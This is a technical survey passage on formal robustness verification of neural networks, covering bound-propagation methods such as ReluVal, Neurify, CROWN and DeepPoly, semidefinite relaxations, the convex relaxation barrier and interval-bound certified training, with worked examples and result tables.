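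The ReluVal paper reports an average speed-up of 200 times over Reluplex on 15 properties, but the results vary widely. On one property ReluVal took a tenth of a second and Reluplex took 43 minutes, a factor of about 24,600. On another, both took more than 32 hours. Because that property accounts for most of ReluVal's total running time, the total fell only by a factor of about 8.5, though the factor would be somewhat larger if Reluplex had run to completion on the properties where it timed out. ReluVal finished one of the properties that Reluplex left undecided after five days in about four hours. Part of the advantage may come from parallel computing, since ReluVal can check separate boxes on separate processor cores.

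ReluVal also found counterexamples that a strong gradient-based attack missed. Wang and colleagues tested both on 40 cases in which the network violates its property. The attack, run from 50 random starting points, found a violation in 24 cases, while ReluVal found one in all 40.

The results on MNIST were more limited. The test network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and classified 98.28% of the test images correctly. Out of 1,000 images, ReluVal proved 956 robust when each pixel could change by one brightness level out of 256, and 721 when it could change by two. Wang and colleagues report that 39.4% of 5,000 images were verified at a radius of up to five levels, about 0.02 on a 0-to-1 scale. This figure probably pools the same 1,000 images at five radii, in which case only 293 of the 1,970 successful proofs came from the three largest radii. The input has 784 pixels, so halving the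 range of one changes the box very little.

### Neurify

Later that year, the same group addressed both weaknesses in a second verifier, Neurify (Wang, Pei and colleagues, 2018, *Efficient Formal Safety Analysis of Neural Networks*). Neurify keeps linear expressions through unstable neurons and splits neurons instead of inputs.

For an unstable neuron with pre-activation z and range [l, u], Neurify bounds the output h by two parallel lines:

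u/(u − l) · z ≤ h ≤ u/(u − l) · (z − l)

Wong and Kolter's fixed α produces these lines. Replacing z with the neuron's expression on both sides gives new expressions in the input, so part of the dependence is preserved.

For a range of [−1, 3], the slope is 3/4. The upper line exceeds the ReLU by at most 0.75, at z = 0, and the lower line falls short by at most 0.75, at both ends of the range. Wang and colleagues prove that no other upper or lower line has a smaller maximum error. ReluVal's constant upper bound of 3 exceeds the ReLU by 3 wherever z is negative. These errors pass through all later layers, so a reduction in error at an early neuron can grow considerably by the output layer.

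After the first unstable neuron, the lower and upper expressions generally differ. Neurify then computes a range for each and relaxes them independently. For example, if the upper expression is positive over the whole box, it needs no relaxation even when the lower expression can be negative. Treating them separately gives tighter bounds than using the neuron's overall range for both.

The new bounds removed, on average, 59.64% more overestimation than ReluVal's symbolic intervals. The gain over plain intervals was modest on three fully connected MNIST networks, where the average output width fell by about half, from 1,271 to 624 on the largest network. These averages include perturbations of up to 25 brightness levels, at which many neurons are unstable.

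If the bounds do not settle a property, Neurify refines them in several steps:

1. It ranks the unstable neurons by how strongly the output can respond to each of them, using bounds on the gradient, and selects the most influential one.
2. It splits the problem by the sign of this neuron's pre-activation, so that the neuron needs no relaxation in either case.
3. A linear program solver checks, in each case, whether any input in the box satisfies the sign condition and makes the lower bound on the margin negative.
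4. If neither case has such an input, the property holds. Otherwise Neurify runs the real network on the solver's answer. If the answer is not a true counterexample, Neurify splits another neuron.

Every bound is an expression in the input, so the linear programs contain only the input variables, however many neurons the network has. Splitting every unstable neuron would remove all relaxation error, so the method is complete in principle, but it relies on proving or refuting the property after splitting far fewer neurons.

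Wang and colleagues report that Neurify was on average 20 times faster than ReluVal on the aircraft networks, but the speed-ups for the 15 properties range from 0.8 to 45 times and average about 16. The gain was largest on networks that had too many inputs for bisection to work. Neurify decided 479 of 500 cases on a malware classifier with 545,334 inputs.

Another test measured how much neuron splitting adds to the linear bounds, using 100 random MNIST images and a convolutional network with Wong and Kolter's architecture, which has 4,804 hidden neurons. At a radius of five brightness levels, the linear bounds alone left 58 images undecided, and splitting reduced this number to 12. At ten levels, the bounds alone decided no images, while splitting proved one robust and found counterexamples for nine. At 15 and 25 levels, every decision was a counterexample.

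Neurify also analyzed a network with 10,276 ReLUs that steers a car from camera images. It checked whether the steering angle stays within 30 degrees of its original value when the pixels change. Neurify proved this for five of ten images when each pixel could change by one level, for one image at two levels, and for none at five levels. At five levels, it found counterexamples for seven images.

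### Fast-Lin and CROWN

Fast-Lin, by Weng and colleagues, uses the same pair of parallel lines as Neurify, which another group developed at about the same time. It computes the bounds layer by layer with matrix products, without search or a solver, so it is incomplete. Weng and colleagues found it at least a hundred times faster than methods that solve linear programs, with bounds of similar quality.

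Zhang, Weng and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions*, extended Fast-Lin to a method called CROWN. It drops the requirement that the two lines be parallel. The upper line stays the same, since no other single line fits the ReLU better from above. The lower line is h ≥ az, where the slope a, between 0 and 1, corresponds to Wong and Kolter's α. CROWN chooses it by a simple rule:

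a = 1 if u ≥ |l|

a = 0 if u < |l|

The rule minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. To the left of zero, the line az lies below the ReLU by a|z|, which gives an area of al²/2. To the right, the gap is (1 − a)z, which gives an area of (1 − a)u²/2. The total area is linear in a, so it is minimised at either a = 0 or a = 1.

For the neuron with range [−1, 3], the upper line is h ≤ 0.75(z + 1). A lower line with slope a = 0 leaves an area of 4.5 between the line and the ReLU, and Fast-Lin's slope of 0.75 leaves 1.5. CROWN chooses a = 1 because 3 is greater than |−1|, which reduces the area to 0.5. For a neuron with range [−3, 1], CROWN would choose a = 0, also leaving an area of 0.5.

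### Substitution back to the input

CROWN and Fast-Lin apply these lines from the output backwards. To bound a margin from below, they start at the last hidden layer. As in the dual network, they replace each output by its lower line if its coefficient in the margin is positive, and by its upper line if the coefficient is negative. The margin now has a lower bound that is linear in the pre-activations of that layer. Replacing these by their weighted sums gives a bound in terms of the layer before. The procedure repeats until only the input remains:

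margin ≥ â₀ · x′ + d for every x′ in the ball

Here â₀ contains the final coefficients of the inputs and d collects the biases and the constants from the upper lines.

The minimum of this linear function over the ball has the same closed form as in Wong and Kolter's J:

lower bound = â₀ · x + d − ε‖â₀‖₁

The formula also covers other ways of measuring a perturbation. For example, if ε limits the Euclidean length of the perturbation, the Euclidean length of â₀ replaces the sum of absolute values ‖â₀‖₁. For an upper bound, the two lines swap roles and the last term changes sign.

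For the one-input network with margin h₂ − h₁ + 1.5, the lower bound needs the upper line for h₁ and the lower line for h₂. The first is h₁ ≤ 0.75(2x + 2) = 1.5x + 1.5. For h₂, whose range is [−2, 4], CROWN takes a = 1 and obtains h₂ ≥ 3x + 1. Together these give

margin ≥ (3x + 1) − (1.5x + 1.5) + 1.5 = 1.5x + 1

which is −0.5 at x = −1. The upper bound uses h₂ ≤ 2x + 2 and h₁ ≥ 2x + 1. The terms in x cancel, and the bound is 2.5 for every input.

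| Method | Lower bound on the margin | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Interval rule, ReluVal | −1.5 | 5.5 |
| Neurify, Fast-Lin | 0.17 | 3.25 |
| CROWN | −0.5 | 2.5 |
| True range | 1.17 | 2.5 |

CROWN's upper bound is exact, but its lower bound is worse than Fast-Lin's and no longer proves that the margin is positive. CROWN chooses each neuron's slope separately to minimise the area between that neuron's linear bounds, which does not always give the best bound on the output. Later verifiers therefore optimise the slopes to tighten the bound on the margin.

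On larger networks, CROWN's rule gave larger certified radii than Fast-Lin's on average. Zhang and colleagues compared the two on 100 test images, with a random rival class for each, using the same trained networks and test images that Weng and colleagues had used for Fast-Lin. On an MNIST network with four layers of 1,024 neurons, CROWN increased the average radius by 21%, from 0.0082 to 0.0100. On a CIFAR-10 network with seven such layers, it increased the average by 26%, from 0.00134 to 0.00169. CROWN took about twice as long to compute. Its CIFAR-10 radius was still less than half a brightness level, so it could not certify that network against the smallest change a stored image can contain.

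CROWN also works for smooth activation functions such as the hyperbolic tangent, which bends downwards for positive inputs. If the neuron's range is entirely positive, the line through the two end points of the curve lies below it and any tangent lies above it. For an entirely negative range, the tangent lies below and the line through the end points lies above. If the range contains zero, each bounding line passes through one end point and is tangent to the curve on the other side of zero. The backward substitution stays the same, and computing the bounds took only about 20% longer than for ReLU networks.

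### The connection to Wong and Kolter's dual bound

With the same lower slopes, backward substitution produces the same coefficients as Wong and Kolter's dual network. The constants agree too. Suppose a neuron has the negative coefficient â. Replacing its output by the upper line gives

â · u/(u − l) · (z − l) = az − al, with a = â · u/(u − l)

where a now stands for the neuron's new coefficient, as in the dual network. Since a is negative, the constant −al equals l · max(−a, 0), which is exactly the correction for an unstable neuron in the formula for J.

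*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* proves this for networks in general. With the slope fixed at u/(u − l), the dual bound equals Fast-Lin's, and with CROWN's rule for the slope it equals CROWN's. In the one-input example, the dual network's bound of 1/6 is therefore the same as Fast-Lin's lower bound of 0.17. Deriving the bound by duality shows how far it can be from the optimum of the linear program, while deriving it by substitution requires no optimisation theory and extends easily to other activation functions.

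DeepPoly, which Singh, Gehr and colleagues published in 2019, belongs to the same family. It comes from abstract interpretation, a technique for proving properties of computer programs by calculating with sets of possible values. DeepPoly stores a lower line, an upper line and a numerical range for every neuron, and substitutes these lines backwards through the network to find the next range. For ReLUs it uses the same area rule as CROWN, so the two methods give the same bounds apart from rounding. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* lists both as improvements on methods that use parallel lines.

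### Zonotopes

A zonotope describes the possible values of a layer by a centre plus a sum of fixed vectors, each multiplied by its own unknown number between −1 and 1. Every input coordinate contributes one of these unknowns. Weighted sums act on the centre and on the vectors exactly, so neurons that share an unknown keep their connection. An unstable ReLU adds a new unknown for its error. With range [−1, 3] and parallel bounding lines, the output becomes

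h = 0.75z + 0.375 + 0.375e

where e lies between −1 and 1. The two extremes of e reproduce the lower and the upper line. DeepZ, a verifier from the group behind DeepPoly, uses this form.

The unknown e records that one error affects several later neurons in the same way, which forward expressions such as Neurify's do not record. Suppose two later neurons compute h + 1 and h + 2, both are active, and the output is the second minus the first, which is always 1. A zonotope gives exactly 1 because the 0.375e terms cancel. Neurify combines the upper expression for one neuron with the lower expression for the other, so its range is 0.25 to 1.75. Backward substitution is also exact, because the coefficients of h cancel before h is replaced by a line.

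### Computing the earlier ranges

Like Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1, CROWN needs the ranges of all earlier layers before it can bound the next one, and it computes those ranges with its own backward passes. It runs a pass from the second hidden layer, uses the resulting ranges to choose the lines that bound that layer's activations, then runs a longer pass from the third, and so on. Zhang and colleagues estimate the total time for m layers of n neurons to be on the order of m²n³. The interval rule takes on the order of mn², a factor of mn less.

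Memory use grows as well. In the MNIST network with 4,804 hidden neurons, the two convolutional layers have 3,136 and 1,568 neurons. A backward pass for all neurons of the second layer produces up to 1,568 × 3,136 coefficients, nearly five million, although many are zero in a convolutional network. The interval rule stores two numbers per neuron. *Direct Interval Propagation Methods using Neural-Network Surrogates for Uncertainty Quantification* (Faza, Wauters and colleagues, 2026) applies both methods to an engineering problem, in which networks predict the response of a physical system from inputs known only as intervals. In these tests, run in auto_LiRPA, a widely used software library for such bounds, CROWN needed substantially more memory than IBP.

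A common shortcut is to take all the hidden ranges from IBP and run a backward pass only for the final margins. In the same MNIST network, two ordinary passes replace the backward bounds for 1,668 hidden neurons, leaving only the nine margins between the true class and the other classes to bound backward. The training method CROWN-IBP is named after this combination. Ehlers had already built his first triangle relaxations from interval ranges in 2017, and Wang and colleagues criticised this in the Neurify paper because loose ranges weaken every relaxation built on them.

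Suppose the first two hidden neurons in the aircraft network again compute 2x + 3y and x + y, and an extra neuron in the next layer subtracts the second from the first and then subtracts 5. Its pre-activation is x + 2y − 5, with a true range of [1, 11], so the neuron is stable. The interval rule gives the wider range [−5, 17] and treats the neuron as unstable.

Suppose this neuron's output is the network's output. With exact ranges, backward substitution gives [1, 11]. With the interval ranges, the lower line has slope 1 and still gives a lower bound of 1. The upper line has slope 17/22 and gives an upper bound of 17/22 · (11 + 5), or about 12.4. The interval rule alone gives [0, 17]. The shortcut recovers most of the precision here because the final pass still uses the cancellation in x + 2y. In a deep network, the interval ranges can be so wide that the lines derived from them are of little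 use.

The table compares the methods for m layers of n neurons, an input of similar size and c margins. The figure for backward bounds is from Zhang and colleagues, and the other entries follow from counting coefficients. All times are orders of magnitude, and memory excludes the network's weights.

| Method | Dependencies kept | Time | Memory | Ranges of earlier layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval rule (IBP) | None between neurons | mn² | n | Computed on the way |
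| Symbolic intervals (ReluVal, Neurify) | Each neuron's dependence on the input; ReluVal drops most of it at unstable neurons | mn³ | n² | Computed on the way |
| Zonotopes (DeepZ) | Dependence on the input and on the errors of earlier unstable neurons | Up to m²n³ | Up to mn² | Computed on the way |
| Backward linear bounds (Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly) | All paths from a neuron to the bounded quantity, combined before the choice of line | m²n³ | n² for coefficients, mn for ranges | Needed first, from further backward passes |
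| Backward linear bounds with IBP ranges | As above for the margins, none for the hidden ranges | cmn² | cn for coefficients, mn for ranges | Needed first, from the interval rule |

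## From loose ranges to smaller certified radii, 2018–2020

A relaxation takes the neuron ranges as given, so a range wider than necessary can lower the bound on the margin and with it the certified radius. The loss depends on the relaxation and on where the extra width lies.

### Slack in the triangle relaxation

For an unstable neuron with range [l, u], the upper line of the triangle lies furthest above the ReLU at z = 0, where the distance is

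−ul/(u − l)

The triangle's area, |l|u/2, is half this distance times the width of the range. The distance is always smaller than both |l| and u, so the end of the range nearer to zero limits it. For the range [−0.1, 1], the distance is about 0.09. Widening the range to [−0.1, 10] raises it only to about 0.10, while widening the original range to [−1, 1] raises it to 0.5.

The triangle relaxation has no slack for a stable neuron, however wide its range, so extra width is especially harmful when it makes a stable neuron appear unstable. For example, if a neuron's true range is [1, 3] but its computed range is [−1, 5], the relaxation allows an output of up to 5/3 at z = 1, where the true output is 1.

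### ReLUs as quadratic constraints

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, replaced the triangle with a relaxation that links the neurons of a layer to one another. It starts from an exact description of the ReLU h = max(z, 0):

h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h(h − z) = 0

The equation makes h equal to either 0 or z, and the inequalities select the larger of the two. The products h² and hz make the problem hard. To remove them, Raghunathan and colleagues collect the number 1, the inputs and the activations (the outputs of the hidden neurons) in a vector v and form the matrix P = vvᵀ, which contains every product of two entries of v. Each constraint is linear in the entries of P. The relaxation replaces the requirement that P has the form vvᵀ with the weaker requirement that P is positive semidefinite, meaning that yᵀPy ≥ 0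 for every vector y. A solver can minimise the margin over all matrices that meet these conditions.

Every positive semidefinite matrix P whose first entry is 1 contains the average values and average products of some random vector, so we can read the relaxed matrix as a table of averages. In the real network, each input produces one value per neuron, so the variance is zero. The relaxation allows variance, and the equation h² = hz only has to hold on average.

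The ranges limit this variance. If an activation x lies in [l, u], then (x − l)(x − u) ≤ 0, which expands to

x² ≤ (l + u)x − lu

In the relaxation, x² is a separate entry of P and can exceed the square of the entry for x. The constraint limits this excess, or variance, to (x − l)(u − x), which reaches its maximum of (u − l)²/4 in the middle of the range. Doubling the width of the range quadruples the maximum variance.

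For a single ReLU with z in [l, u], these constraints allow an output of up to (z + √s)/2, where s is the entry for z². At z = 0, the maximum is √(−lu)/2. This equals 0.5 for the range [−1, 1], the same as for the triangle, but 1 for [−1, 4], where the triangle allows 0.8. The relaxation is also loose for stable neurons. For z in [0, 2], it allows an output of about 1.21 at z = 1, where the true output is 1, unless the program replaces the stable ReLU with its linear function.

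The advantage appears when several neurons share inputs. Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate this with two inputs between −ε and ε and two neurons:

h₁ = max(x₁ + x₂, 0), h₂ = max(x₁ − x₂, 0)

The largest possible value of h₁ + h₂ is 2ε. With the exact range [−2ε, 2ε] for both pre-activations, the triangle relaxations allow 3ε, because each output can reach the upper edge of its triangle regardless of the other. The semidefinite relaxation allows (1 + √2)ε, or about 2.41ε. It is tighter because the squares of the two pre-activations add up to 2x₁² + 2x₂², which cannot exceed 4ε², so if one square is large, the other must be small.

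This difference grows with the size of the layer. For a layer of m neurons with d inputs, random weights of ±1 and a radius of 1, Raghunathan and colleagues prove that the triangle's upper bound on the sum of the outputs is at least md/2. The semidefinite bound is, with high probability, at most a constant times m√d + d√m. When m equals d, the ratio of the triangle bound to the semidefinite bound therefore grows at least in proportion to √d, with high probability.

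### Semidefinite certificates with interval ranges

Raghunathan and colleagues computed the ranges of the hidden layers with interval arithmetic. They tested the relaxation at a radius of 0.1 on three MNIST networks that had not been trained for it. Two had a single hidden layer of 500 neurons, one trained with a bound on its gradient and the other with Wong and Kolter's dual bound. The third had hidden layers of 200, 100 and 50 neurons and was trained on PGD attacks. The table gives the share of 1,000 test images that each method failed to certify, next to the error under a PGD attack, which is a lower limit on that share.

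| Training of the network | PGD attack | Semidefinite | Triangle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient bound | 15% | 20% | 97% |
| Dual bound | 18% | 20% | 22% |
| PGD attacks | 9% | 18% | 100% |

The semidefinite certificates took about 25 minutes per image on a four-core processor, compared with five for the linear program. They were tighter than the linear program's certificates even on the network trained for the triangle relaxation.

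The triangle relaxation probably failed on the gradient-trained network because too many neurons were unstable. For a typical image, about 75% of the hidden neurons were unstable, compared with 20% in the network trained on the dual bound. Loose ranges cannot explain the failure, because the network has only one hidden layer, whose interval ranges are exact. On the attack-trained network, loose interval ranges may have contributed, because the linear program used interval ranges in all three hidden layers and they are exact only in the first.

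The attack-trained network is also the only one of the three whose semidefinite program uses ranges for hidden neurons. Without the constraints that contain these ranges, the program failed to certify more than 90% of the images. Raghunathan and colleagues concluded that interval ranges were sufficient for good certificates, and added that tighter ones might improve the results. Their test compares interval ranges with no ranges, so it shows that the ranges matter but not how much tightening them would help.

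### One network, three certified radii

A small example isolates the effect of the ranges on the triangle. Let the input x lie in [1 − t, 1 + t], where t is the perturbation radius, and let

p = ReLU(2x) − ReLU(x)

q = ReLU(p)

margin = 1.5 − q

As long as x is positive, p = x and q = x, so the margin is 1.5 − x. The margin stays positive for all allowed inputs if t < 1/2, so the true radius is 1/2.

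Interval arithmetic gives 2x the range [2 − 2t, 2 + 2t] and x the range [1 − t, 1 + t]. Subtracting the second from the first gives p the range [1 − 3t, 1 + 3t], three times as wide as its true range. The upper bound on q is 1 + 3t, so interval arithmetic alone certifies the prediction only for t < 1/6.

Now use these interval ranges in the triangle relaxation. The neurons that compute ReLU(2x) and ReLU(x) are stable, so the linear program keeps the relation p = x. Up to t = 1/3, the computed lower end of p is not negative. The last neuron is then stable as well, and the relaxation is exact. Beyond 1/3, the lower end is negative, and the program treats this neuron as unstable although p never falls below 1 − t. With l = 1 − 3t and u = 1 + 3t, the upper line gives

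q ≤ (1 + 3t)(p − 1 + 3t)/(6t)

The largest value of p is 1 + t, so q ≤ 2(1 + 3t)/3. This stays below 1.5 for t < 5/12.

With the exact range [1 − t, 1 + t], the last neuron is stable for every t up to 1, and the same relaxation certifies the full radius of 1/2. The difference between 5/12 and 1/2 comes entirely from the range used for p. CROWN gives the same two radii, 5/12 with interval ranges and 1/2 with ranges from its own backward passes.

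### How errors compound over layers

Feeding q into a second copy of the same block, and the result into a third, shows the effect of depth. For positive inputs, each block returns its input unchanged, so the true radius remains 1/2. But the interval rule triples the width in every block, so after two blocks the computed range of the pre-activation is [1 − 9t, 1 + 9t], and the last neuron looks unstable once t exceeds 1/9.

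| Number of blocks | Intervals alone | Triangle with interval ranges | Triangle with exact ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.167 | 0.417 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.056 | 0.189 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.070 | 0.5 |

The linear program still encodes that each block returns its input, but this helps little once the last triangle has become too large. The triangle recovers three quarters of the difference between the interval radius and the true radius with one block, but only about a tenth with three.

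Ranges computed from a relaxation also get looser from layer to layer if some early neurons really are unstable. The triangles for those neurons add slack, which widens the ranges in the next layer. The wider ranges make the triangles there larger and can cause more stable neurons to be treated as unstable. *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* lists this recursion as one of three sources of looseness. The others are the error at each unstable neuron and the use of a separate range for every neuron, which ignores how the neurons in a layer vary together.

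### Dvijotham and colleagues' dual method

Since ranges affect every later bound, it can pay to tighten them before computing the margin. Dvijotham, Stanforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Dual Approach to Scalable Verification of Deep Networks*, developed a method that can do both with the same calculation. It starts from the exact network and adds a penalty for every equation that ties the layers together:

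margin + Σ μₖ·(zₖ − Wₖhₖ₋₁ − bₖ) + Σ λₖ·(hₖ − max(zₖ, 0))

The sums run over the hidden layers, the margin is a linear function of the last layer's outputs, and the vectors μₖ and λₖ contain one multiplier per neuron. For any actual input, all the brackets are zero and the expression equals the margin. The method ignores the connections between the variables and minimises the expression over each variable's own range. The result can't exceed the true worst margin, whatever the multipliers.

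Without the connections, the minimisation splits into many small problems. For a ReLU neuron, the problem is to minimise μz − λ max(z, 0) over the neuron's range, from l to u. This function is linear on each side of 0, so its minimum lies at l, at u or, if the range contains it, at 0. With fixed multipliers, a wider range can lower the bound but cannot raise it.

Dvijotham and colleagues then adjust the multipliers iteratively to raise the bound, whereas Wong and Kolter's backward pass sets them by a fixed rule. The optimisation can stop at any time and still give a valid bound. The approach also works for other activation functions, as long as the one-variable problem is easy to solve.

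The first set of ranges comes from interval arithmetic. Dvijotham and colleagues warn that these ranges can be quite loose and that the quality of the final bound depends crucially on them. They then tighten the ranges as Ehlers did, but by solving their dual problem instead of a linear program, and use the tighter ranges to bound the margin. Being able to stop early is especially useful here because a network has many more hidden neurons than margins.

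Dvijotham and colleagues ran their image experiments mainly on networks with smooth activations, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and allowed 300 seconds for each pair of image and rival class. On ordinary networks, the verified error nearly matched the error under attack for changes of up to about two brightness levels. For ReLU networks, they proved that the best multipliers give exactly the same bound as Ehlers's linear program with the same ranges, so starting from the exact network gave no tighter bound than the triangle relaxation.

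### The convex relaxation barrier

Penalising violations of the exact ReLU gives no stronger a bound than penalising violations of its triangle relaxation. For one neuron, μz − λh is linear in (z, h), so its minimum over the graph of the ReLU equals its minimum over the graph's convex hull, which is the triangle.

*A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks* extends this result to a large class of methods and activation functions. It considers every relaxation that replaces each activation layer with a convex set over the box of its neuron ranges. The tightest such relaxation uses the smallest convex set for each layer, which for ReLUs means one triangle per neuron. For given ranges, no method in this class can therefore give tighter bounds than the linear program with these triangles. The paper calls this limit a convex relaxation barrier, and it applies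 to Fast-Lin, CROWN, DeepPoly and both dual approaches.

Exact ranges don't remove the barrier. In the example with h₁ and h₂, both ranges were exact, yet the triangles allowed a sum of 3ε instead of 2ε. Semidefinite relaxations fall outside the class because they link neurons within a layer, and branch and bound does because it splits unstable neurons into cases.

The theorem does not reveal how far existing methods were from the limit. The paper therefore compares three ways of using the same relaxation:

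- LP-GREEDY uses Wong and Kolter's Algorithm 1 for the hidden ranges and for the margin.
- LP-LAST takes the hidden ranges from Algorithm 1 but solves the final linear programs for the margins exactly.
- LP-ALL also computes every hidden range by solving linear programs exactly, layer by layer.

LP-ALL gives the best result any method in the class can reach. The experiments required solving about 100 million linear programs, which took more than 22 years of processor time on a cluster of 1,000 machines. At ten seconds per program, LP-ALL takes about 11 days on a single machine to process ten images with a network of 10,000 neurons.

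### How much of the gap came from the ranges

One set of experiments measured upper limits on the error under the worst permitted attack, for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons on MNIST images. The exact solver, which uses the mixed-integer encoding, had an hour per image. Where it ran out of time, the table gives lower and upper limits on the true error.

| Training and radius | PGD attack | Exact solver | LP-ALL | LP-GREEDY |
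|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, 0.02 | 10.06% | 10.16–13.48% | 26.41% | 35.11% |
| PGD attacks, 0.1 | 15.86% | 16.25–34.37% | 61.59% | 71.34% |
| Dual bound, 0.1 | 13.39% | 14.45% | 17.24% | 18.32% |
| Dual bound, 0.3 | 57.29% | 59.85% | 60.17% | 66.85% |

LP-ALL closed 35% to 40% of the gap between LP-GREEDY's bound and the true error on the network with standard training, and 95% on the network trained with the dual bound at a radius of 0.3. The barrier therefore hardly mattered for the second network, but its true error is about 60%, which limits the practical value of the tighter certificate.

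These figures reflect both better ranges and an exact final program. Another set of experiments separates the two effects by comparing the certified radii of LP-LAST and LP-ALL, which differ only in the ranges they use for hidden neurons. The table shows mean radii over ten test images. The PGD attack gives an upper limit on the true radius. The small convolutional network has the architecture from Wong and Kolter's 2017 experiments, and the deeper one has four convolutional layers.

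| Network and training | LP-GREEDY | LP-LAST | LP-ALL | PGD limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 hidden layers of 100, standard | 0.0142 | 0.0151 | 0.0158 | 0.0281 |
| MNIST, 9 hidden layers of 500, standard | 0.0126 | 0.0133 | 0.0168 | 0.0458 |
| MNIST, deeper convolutional, standard | 0.0061 | 0.0064 | 0.0088 | 0.0433 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, standard | 0.0150 | 0.0163 | 0.0189 | 0.0527 |
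| MNIST, small convolutional, PGD attacks | 0.0734 | 0.0771 | 0.0859 | 0.1552 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, dual bound | 0.1532 | 0.1608 | 0.1608 | 0.2267 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, standard | 0.0075 | 0.0079 | 0.0085 | 0.0201 |

Across the ten MNIST networks with standard training, better ranges raised the mean certified radius by between 5% and 36%. The smallest increase was on the network with two hidden layers and the largest on the deeper convolutional one, which fits the way range errors compound. Better ranges closed only 4% to 12% of the gap between LP-GREEDY and the PGD limit, and solving the final program exactly closed another 1% to 7%. Between 85% and 93% of the gap remained even with the best ranges that the triangle relaxation can provide.

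Some of these differences are uncertain. The search for LP-LAST and LP-ALL stopped at a tolerance of 5% of LP-GREEDY's radius, so smaller improvements may not show up. On the small network trained with the dual bound, both methods exceed LP-GREEDY by exactly 5%, so their equal values do not prove that the ranges had no effect. Part of the remaining gap may exist because PGD can miss the nearest adversarial example.

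The comparison also starts from Algorithm 1, whose ranges are already much tighter than interval ranges on ordinarily trained networks. It therefore does not measure the loss from using interval ranges, which can be far greater. LP-ALL's hidden ranges are also inexact, because they come from the triangle relaxation. The part that remained therefore still includes some looseness in the ranges, and removing that looseness requires a relaxation that goes beyond one triangle per neuron.

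### Relaxing the weighted sum and the ReLU together

*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (Tjandraatmadja, Anderson and colleagues, 2020) presents a tighter relaxation that still handles one neuron at a time. It relates the neuron's output to all of the neuron's inputs, each with its own range, rather than only to the pre-activation, as the triangle relaxation does.

For the neuron h = max(x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) with both inputs between 0 and 1, the pre-activation has the exact range [−1, 1], so the upper line of the triangle is h ≤ (x₁ + x₂)/2. At x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, this line allows an output of 0.5, although the true output is 0. The smallest convex set in terms of x₁, x₂ and h instead has two upper bounds, h ≤ x₁ and h ≤ x₂, and the second limits the output to 0 at this point.

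The triangle is looser because it only uses the sum of the inputs. The inputs also sum to 1 at the midpoint between the corners (0, 0) and (1, 1), where any convex relaxation must allow an output of 0.5. The tighter relaxation's advantage can grow in proportion to the number of inputs.

A neuron with many inputs may need exponentially many such inequalities. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues showed that, for any given point, an algorithm can find the most violated one in time proportional to the number of inputs. They built two verifiers on this result. FastC2V starts with DeepPoly's lines and replaces some of the upper lines with violated inequalities. OptC2V adds the inequalities to the linear program in three rounds.

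Both verifiers compute their own ranges neuron by neuron, working forwards through the network, and use the interval range wherever it is tighter. The interval range can be tighter even than one from a more elaborate method. For a ReLU with pre-activation range [−1, 2], DeepPoly uses the lower line h ≥ z, so its lower bound on the output is −1, while the interval rule gives 0. If the next neuron's pre-activation equals this output, that neuron is unstable under DeepPoly's range but stable under the interval range.

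Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested the methods on seven networks, using the images each network classified correctly among the first 1,000 test images. On an MNIST network from a public collection, labelled 6x100 and tested at a radius of 0.026, DeepPoly verified 160 images, the linear program with triangles at every neuron verified 201, FastC2V verified 279, and OptC2V verified 429. Attacks showed that at most 842 images could be robust. FastC2V verified more images than the triangle program on six of the seven networks, and it was faster. On 6x100, FastC2V took about nine seconds per image and the triangle program took 50. On the largest fully connected network, FastC2V took 57 seconds and the triangle program took 47 minutes.

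These results show that the barrier can be passed with moderate computation. Each method used its own relaxation for both the hidden neurons and the final margin, so we cannot tell from them how much of the gain came from better ranges.

### Semidefinite bounds on larger networks

The semidefinite relaxation also passes the barrier, but the standard solvers that Raghunathan and colleagues used need memory that grows with the fourth power of the number of neurons. Dathathri, Dvijotham and colleagues (2020), in *Enabling certification of verification-agnostic networks via memory-efficient semidefinite programming*, reduced this to linear growth by solving the dual problem with a first-order method, which improves the multipliers step by step using only gradient-like information. Each step takes a fixed number of forward and backward passes through the network, without storing the matrix.

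The dual problem requires a matrix that depends on the multipliers to be positive semidefinite. If the matrix's smallest eigenvalue is negative, the method adds just enough to the diagonal to correct this and subtracts a corresponding amount from the bound on the margin. Every step therefore gives a valid bound, and the method can stop as soon as the bound proves the property.

Dathathri and colleagues take the ranges from existing bound propagation methods and use them to rescale every activation to the interval from −1 to 1. In the original units, raising a diagonal entry loosens the certified bound by an amount proportional to (u − l)²/4, the same quantity that limits the variance in the semidefinite relaxation. Each such repair therefore loosens the bound more when the neuron's range is loose.

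On a convolutional MNIST network trained on adversarial examples, the method raised certified accuracy at a radius of 0.1 to 88%, from 1% with linear programming. On a CIFAR-10 network with the same architecture and training, it raised certified accuracy at a radius of 2/255 from 6% to 40%.

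## Training with interval bounds, 2018–2021

Semidefinite methods tighten the bound on a given network. Certified training can instead keep a loose bound that needs little computation and change the weights until the bound is tight enough. In 2017, Wong and Kolter judged interval bounds useless for robust classification. Over the next four years, several groups trained networks with interval bounds and, for most perturbation radii, obtained lower verified errors than with tighter bounds.

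### DiffAI and MixTrain

*Differentiable Abstract Interpretation for Provably Robust Neural Networks* (Mirman, Gehr and Vechev, 2018) turned abstract interpretation, the technique behind DeepPoly, into a training method. Its system, DiffAI, sends a set of possible values through the network instead of a single input. Each layer has a rule that takes a description of the incoming set and returns a set containing every possible output. Gradient descent can then reduce the loss at the worst point of the final set. The sets can be described as boxes, which give the interval rule, or as zonotopes, which are more precise because they keep more of the dependence between neurons but need more computation.

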